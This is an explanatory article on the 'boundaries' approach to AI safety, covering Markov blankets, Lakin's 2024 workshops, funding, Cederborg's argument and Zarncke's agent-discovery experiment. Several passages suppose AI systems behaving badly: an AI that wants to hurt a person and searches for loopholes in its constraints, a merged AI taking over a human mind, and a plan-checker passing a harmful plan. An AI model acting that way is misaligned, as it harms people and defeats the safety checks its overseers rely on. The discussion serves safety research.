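Bruineberg and colleagues don't rule out Friston blankets, but they argue that treating a blanket as a real edge requires further philosophical premises, which the success of the mathematics doesn't supply. One published commentary, *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", because a creature that wants to learn from its own actions has to form a picture of where it ends and the world begins. Aguilera and Buckley's *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* (2022) traces the intuition behind blankets to networks without loops or time. Living bodies are full of feedback loops, so the dispute about blankets overlaps with the question about time.

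Davidad's plan mostly withstands this criticism. He intended humans to help build the world-model, so they could put the boundaries where they wanted them, and a Pearl blanket would be enough. But the safety check is then only as good as the model. If the modellers draw someone's boundary in the wrong place, a plan that injures that person could pass. The criticism is more serious for Critch, because he wanted boundaries that outsiders can detect by measuring the flow of information, and the result depends on which variables they choose. He tried to avoid this by defining everything in terms of the complete state of the world, but no one can measure that.

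### Projects that could start soon

People had written least about the question of empirical projects. Lakin and davidad didn't discuss any experiments in their dialogue, and the closest thing to a proposal in the call was its passage on protecting critical infrastructure. Engineers could start that work before anyone settled the argument about Markov blankets, but because the work doesn't depend on that argument, they would learn little from it about whether an AI can find the boundary of a living thing.

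Another lead in the compilation was one of Wentworth's questions, how modular trained neural networks are, which researchers can study in existing networks. Critch's 2022 plan for the company Encultured AI, also in the compilation, suggested that the principles for respecting boundaries might be simple enough to carry over from one species or scale to another. Researchers could test that by training a system to respect the boundaries of simulated cells, then seeing how it treats simulated animals.

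Demski's grasshopper would make a good first experiment. Researchers could simulate a small world containing a creature that moves in response to what it senses. They could then give a program the raw state of every region, without telling it where the creature is, and see whether it can find the creature's boundary from the flow of information alone.

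## What the workshop produced and how the mathematical workshop differed

Very little about the three days in February is public. In April 2024 Lakin published the dates and the guest list, and referred readers to a personal retrospective by Miyazono for the discussions, but it no longer seems to be available. Miyazono's newsletter at the end of February briefly mentioned the meeting and the grant. He didn't mention boundaries in any of the four main goals he set there for Atlas Computing's year. So it is unclear how the group answered Lakin's five questions, or whether Critch and Demski argued about Markov blankets.

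### Violation and dissolution

One published idea clearly came out of the workshop. In *Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution*, posted on 26 February 2024, Lakin wrote that the distinction in the title had become clear while he was talking to Critch there.

A violation overrides an agent's control of its boundary but leaves the boundary working, while a dissolution destroys the agent's ability to control any boundary. Injecting harmless saline into someone's arm is a violation, and injecting a deadly poison is a dissolution. Lakin drew the same contrast between stealing from a house and burning it down, and between entering a closed country illegally and overthrowing its government. Lakin thought preventing dissolution matters more for keeping agents safe.

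Critch's infiltration measure can't draw this line by itself, because the saline and the poison enter through the same needle and bits don't measure damage. His definition of a living system works better, since the poison ends the process by which the body keeps itself going and the saline doesn't. But if dissolution is the worse of the two harms, a guardian AI may violate someone's boundary to prevent it, for example by injecting an antidote into a poisoned person who refuses treatment. The AI is then weighing one harm against another, and Lakin was uncomfortable with that when the commenter brought up killing Hitler.

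One reader asked how to classify welcome crossings, such as a vaccination you agreed to or a dinner guest eating your food. Lakin's two categories don't cover these, so they still need a boundary protocol. Another reader asked about someone who has to submit to several saline injections a day, all harmless so far, or who can never accumulate possessions because they keep disappearing. Enough violations might add up to a dissolution. That counts against using a maximum to combine the time steps in Critch's formula, because a year of daily injections would then score no worse than one injection.

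Davidad had told Lakin he hoped the guests would start formalising protocols. Two weeks after the meeting, Lakin noted that Critch hadn't yet written about the idea online.

On 27 March, Lakin also posted a question about cyborgism, the idea of combining people with AI so that together they can do more than either could alone. The question probably didn't come out of the workshop, since it doesn't mention it and develops a post from January. Lakin's work had mostly been about protecting boundaries from the outside, which Lakin compared to keeping a child safe by keeping them indoors all day. Lakin suggested that helping people defend their own boundaries might be better. A commenter replied that secure boundaries have drawbacks, giving the examples of pre-industrial Japan, which shut out foreign influence and fell behind technologically, and the two halves of a brain, which work well together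 because neither has to guard against the other. The commenter also asked how anyone could trust an AI they were merging with not to take over their mind. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because merging with an AI means opening a boundary to it.

### A workshop for mathematicians

In January, Lakin was already planning the larger workshop that davidad had asked for. It was going to last five days at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Baltieri, a guest at the February workshop, helped Lakin and Miyazono set up the larger one.

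| | Conceptual workshop | Mathematical workshop |
|---|---|---|
| When | 10–12 February 2024 | April 2024, four or five days |
| Where | Austin, Texas, according to the call | Berkeley, California |
| Purpose | explore what people might want to do with boundaries | make the design decisions that a concrete mathematical model needs |
| Guests | 13 people including the organisers, many from AI safety | mostly category theorists and artificial-life researchers |
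| Format | unpublished | talks, discussions, small groups and a day mainly for writing |
| Known written output | Lakin's post on dissolution, Miyazono's retrospective | at least four write-ups and a retrospective |

Lakin announced a five-day workshop, but Miyazono describes four days, from Thursday to Sunday. Lakin posted on Thursday 11 April that the workshop was running "this week", so the sessions Miyazono describes probably took place on 11–14 April.

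Miyazono guessed that about 40% of those attending would normally go to conferences on applied category theory, which studies how structures relate and fit together, and that another 40% came from artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in simulations and other artificial systems. Few people attended both workshops. The organisers had intended more overlap, but many people weren't available. Davidad couldn't come either, which was a real loss because the February meeting was supposed to work out what boundaries were for and he had the most specific use in mind. Mathematicians can make a model precise without him, but it is harder for them to know which simplifications would still work for his plan.

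His absence also left more of the moderating to Miyazono, who found that he didn't know enough mathematics for it. Baltieri took over with Brendan Fong of the Topos Institute, a research organisation that works on category theory.

On the first day, after a talk by Martin Biehl, one small group tried to describe things by the wholes they take part in rather than by their parts. Another worked on gliders, small patterns that move across the grid in the Game of Life, a simulated world with very simple rules. A glider raises the same difficulty as Demski's grasshopper. It keeps its identity as it moves, but no fixed set of squares contains it for long.

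On Friday morning Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk on control theory, the study of how one system keeps another in a desired state. The group liked it so much that they agreed to spend the rest of the workshop on related ideas. Virgo spoke about the good regulator theorem, according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. As a rough illustration, a thermostat holding a room at 20 degrees has to behave differently when the room is cold and when it is warm, so its state has to carry information about the room. One of the small groups tried to generalise a related principle, the law of requisite variety, by which a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces; a thermostat that controls only a heater, for example, cannot cool a room that gets too hot.

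Saturday was mainly for writing. Miyazono had learned from the February meeting that people need a large block of time to write anything, and the greater output this time suggests he was right. Biehl alone wrote two pieces.

### Negotiating what "system" means

More mathematical training did not make agreement easy. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries*, written by one of the institute's researchers who attended, describes how a small group spent Friday afternoon listing the key words and symbols in Virgo's talk. One of them was

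$$h: E\times A\to E\times A$$

If $E$ is the set of possible states of the environment and $A$ is the set of possible states of the agent, then $h$ takes the current state of both and returns their next state. Virgo had ordinary sets and an ordinary function in mind, but each listener translated the symbols into their own preferred mathematics, and the conversations became "fraught and halting".

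How $h$ is read can change the answer to a question about safety. If $h$ is an ordinary function, the present state determines the next one, and an agent either survives or dies. If $h$ returns a range of possible next states, the agent may survive in some and die in others. Two people could then disagree about whether an action threatens the agent without noticing that only one of them is assuming a deterministic world.

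The researcher was happy to argue at a boundaries workshop about what "boundary" and "boundary violation" mean, but didn't want to argue first about "system" and "dynamics". The researcher proposed that the organisers of any later workshop define the basic terms beforehand. Participants could still change a definition, but only if they had a proof, or at least something slightly stronger than intuition, showing that the change was necessary.

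The researcher suggested starting from a theory of systems by David Jaz Myers. In this theory every system has an interface, and an interaction is a way of connecting several interfaces into a larger one. If $\phi$ connects interfaces $s_1,\dots,s_n$ into an interface $t$, and each $S_i$ is a system with interface $s_i$, then the connected whole is

$$\mathsf{Sys}(\phi)(S_1,\dots,S_n)$$

which is itself a system with interface $t$. For example, a thermostat takes in a temperature and puts out a signal to the heater, and a heated room takes in the signal and puts out a temperature. Connecting them gives one system that regulates itself.

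This defines what joining systems means. But to make sense of Virgo's talk, the group still needed definitions of a state space, a region of that space that a system never leaves once inside, time, and a part of a system. Critch's definition begins by dividing the world into parts and following them through time, so some of the missing definitions are rather central to it. Myers's theory seems best suited to systems whose edges someone has already drawn, but an AI that has to protect people would first need to find the edges.

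Miyazono took away a distinction between two kinds of boundary that might be more useful for safety than any of the formalism. He thought "membrane" was a good name for physical boundaries, because they separate an agent's body from its environment. He suggested calling the other kind, ranges of some quantity, "margins" or "viability regimes". For example, skin is a membrane, and the range of body temperatures a person can survive is a margin. The two are easy to confuse. When explaining why boundaries are useful, the Topos researcher listed the walls of a home, the borders of a nation and the temperature setting on a thermostat together.

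Separating a person's physical boundary from the range in which they can live helps with several of the cases that had troubled Lakin and davidad. Starvation takes a person outside that range without piercing their skin, while a harmless saline injection pierces the skin but leaves them well inside the range. A safety specification could therefore include both kinds of limit, but somebody has to choose the margins. This is fairly easy for body temperature, but Miyazono also spoke of the line between an agent's happy and sad states, which reintroduces the preferences that Critch had hoped to do without.

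Virgo's talk and most of what followed it were closer to margins than to membranes, because a regulator is meant to keep some quantity where it should be. Nobody at the workshop seems to have produced a replacement for Critch's definition.

### The link to Safeguarded AI

By the week of the workshop, davidad's Safeguarded AI programme was taking applications for its first phase. The programme is run by ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Lakin put its funding at more than $74 million over four years.

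Miyazono saw a possible use for boundaries there. He imagined the programme producing separate collections of compatible scientific models instead of one model of everything. Someone who specified a boundary violation in one collection would want to be able to identify the same violation confidently in another. For instance, a chemical model might describe a poisoning as a concentration in the blood, and a medical model as a failing heart. If a plan-checker can't match the two descriptions, it could reject a plan under one model and accept it under the other. Miyazono thought this was a concrete problem worth solving, but warned that solving it could lead far from Critch's four-part definition.

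He, Baltieri and Fong were discussing a continuation when he wrote this, and he was looking for money to fund work on the open problems. Virgo and Biehl later joined a panel at a workshop in Kyoto that took up some of the issues from Berkeley. They also returned to Virgo's theme with Baltieri and Matteo Capucci in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025). The paper acknowledges ARIA's funding of Capucci and thanks two researchers for discussions, but doesn't mention the workshop, and they may well have written it even if the workshop hadn't happened. It is unclear whether the Safeguarded AI programme has used boundaries in any of its safety criteria.

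### Where the $40,000 went

Lakin had asked for the ACX grant as a seed fund to pay "cooks" to start on empirical projects straight after the February meeting. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024), Scott Alexander wrote that he had mostly wanted to avoid funding AI alignment that year. He gave the grant because the evaluators liked Lakin and Miyazono, and because if the two could pass the money on to promising alignment projects, he wouldn't have to work out which projects those were.

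The plan changed before the workshop began. On 6 February Lakin asked whether any money not used for projects could pay for the mathematical workshop instead, and two days later Alexander agreed. In the final report, Lakin listed that workshop as the main expense and three smaller payments from what was left:

- $3,000 on 1 June 2024 to Thomas Cederborg, for work on definitions of autonomy and boundaries;
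- $3,000 on 20 July for Baltieri to travel from Japan to ILIAD, a conference on the theory of AI alignment;
- $4,100 on 9 September for a project of Tushant Jha's that Lakin wasn't sure could be named publicly.

These payments total $10,100. If they used up the remainder, about $29,900 went to the mathematical workshop, well below the roughly $75,000 Lakin had expected it to cost. Jha and Baltieri, the only recipients who had attended the February meeting, received $7,100 between them. None of the payments was clearly for an empirical project.

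Lakin had Alexander's permission for all this, and paying for a workshop that davidad wanted was a reasonable use of the money. But this makes the grant poor evidence of what the February meeting achieved. The entry for the conceptual workshop in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* reports only that it was "completed successfully" and links to a write-up. Lakin's final report links to the retrospective on the mathematical workshop for results.

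### Cederborg's argument

The payment to Cederborg led to an argument published in September 2024, in which Cederborg thanked Lakin for the funding. The argument covers a fairly specific situation in which a powerful AI acts on its own, takes its goals from billions of people by the same rules for everyone, and gives everyone the same kind of membrane.

Suppose the membrane around a man called Steve is perfect, meaning that the AI never changes anything he does or experiences and never reads any information inside him. The AI can still hurt him by creating minds he would care about and making them suffer somewhere he will never hear of. It doesn't need to look inside Steve to know which minds to create, because Bob can tell it. Bob wants to hurt Steve and knew him before anyone built the AI.

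Forbidding this attack and every other one that people can think of wouldn't reliably protect Steve, because an AI that wants to hurt him will look for others and is clever enough to find some that no human would think of. Cederborg concludes that the membrane has to stop the AI from wanting to hurt Steve. It can do that only if it covers the decision about which preferences concerning Steve the AI adopts.

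Extending Steve's membrane over everything he cares about fails when he and someone else care about the same historical monument and want the AI to treat it differently. Cederborg's extension avoids this conflict because it governs what the AI may want rather than outcomes in the world. The AI could still do things to the monument that Steve hates, so the feature is necessary in this situation but far from sufficient. A designer can use it to reject proposals that clearly lack it.

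Cederborg used a similar case against davidad's idea of letting people negotiate only over AI actions that leave everyone at least as well off as they would be with no AI. In the example, two zealots each regard the other as a heretic and would object to any AI that failed to punish heretics. No action is acceptable to both, so if a population of billions includes even two such people, the list of permitted actions is empty.

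The point about loopholes is strong. It is less clear that the hidden suffering harms Steve, since philosophers disagree about whether something you never learn of can be bad for you, but the suffering minds are victims either way. The bigger problem is that the extended membrane is no longer a boundary in Critch's sense. It surrounds a decision inside an AI, and nobody could find it by measuring the information that flows in and out of Steve. The argument may not apply to Davidad's plan, because his boxed AI would only supply plans for people to check and would never act on its own wishes about anyone.

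### Finding agents in raw data

Interest in boundaries seems to have faded after 2024, at least on LessWrong. The topic page that Lakin maintains as Chipmonk lists seventeen posts from 2023 and one from 2025, though these counts may exaggerate the decline because people have to remember to add posts to the page. Lakin's latest post on the list, from October 2024, argues that boundaries are necessary for autonomy.

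The post from December 2025, Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, describes an experiment close to the one suggested by Demski's grasshopper example. Zarncke, who runs a German nonprofit for alignment research, simulated several simple agents in a shared environment, recorded all the variables, and wrote a program to find the agents without data on which variables belonged to which agent.

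The program discards variables that hardly change and groups the rest by how much information they share. It then tests whether each group has an approximate Markov blanket. If the test fails, it tries again with fewer groups. When a set of groups passes, it sorts each group's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states. With $I$ for the internal variables, $S$ for the inputs, $A$ for the outputs and $E$ for everything else, the exact version of the condition is

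$$P(I_{t+1},E_{t+1}\mid I_t,S_t,A_t)=P(I_{t+1}\mid I_t,S_t,A_t)\,P(E_{t+1}\mid I_t,S_t,A_t)$$

Zarncke's condition is that, once you know the agent's present state, its next internal state should give no further information about the environment at that next step. Critch's test differs slightly, comparing the agent's next state with the environment's present one. Suppose the environment is a fresh coin toss at every step, and the agent's internal state records each result one step later. Critch's measure gives 1 bit of infiltration, but Zarncke's condition still holds because the next toss is independent of the last one.

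The simulations worked only under favourable conditions. The program often misclassified variables that seldom change, so Zarncke redesigned the simulated agents to avoid rare changes. It also treated identically behaving agents as a single agent, such as separate solar panels responding to the same sunlight. When agents shared resources or otherwise interacted, the program quickly merged them.

The merging is the most worrying result for a plan like davidad's, because people interact all the time. If a guardian AI treated a married couple as a single agent, one of them could attack the other without crossing the boundary the AI was guarding. Zarncke suggests that real agents have leaky boundaries, located where the agent can still act effectively on its inputs, but the program doesn't yet find boundaries that way.

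Zarncke's method also doesn't solve the grasshopper problem. Zarncke thinks a program could follow a moving agent through quantities that stay the same as it moves, and points to an existing machine-learning method that might find them, but the program described in the post works on groups of recorded variables. Zarncke also warns that a hidden common cause could make the program draw boundaries in the wrong places, that it can't see inside humans, and that it may need an impractical amount of computation. Zarncke says the method can't yet find agents in real-world data.

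Zarncke lists Critch's series and a September 2023 post by Lakin as related work, but doesn't mention either workshop. The purpose has also changed. Lakin and davidad wanted an AI to recognise people so that it could leave them intact, while Zarncke mainly wants to help people detect AI agents. Foresight Institute's 2026 entry *Gunnar Zarncke* describes the project as a way to steer AI systems and to give regulators tools for detecting agents without relying on what their designers say.
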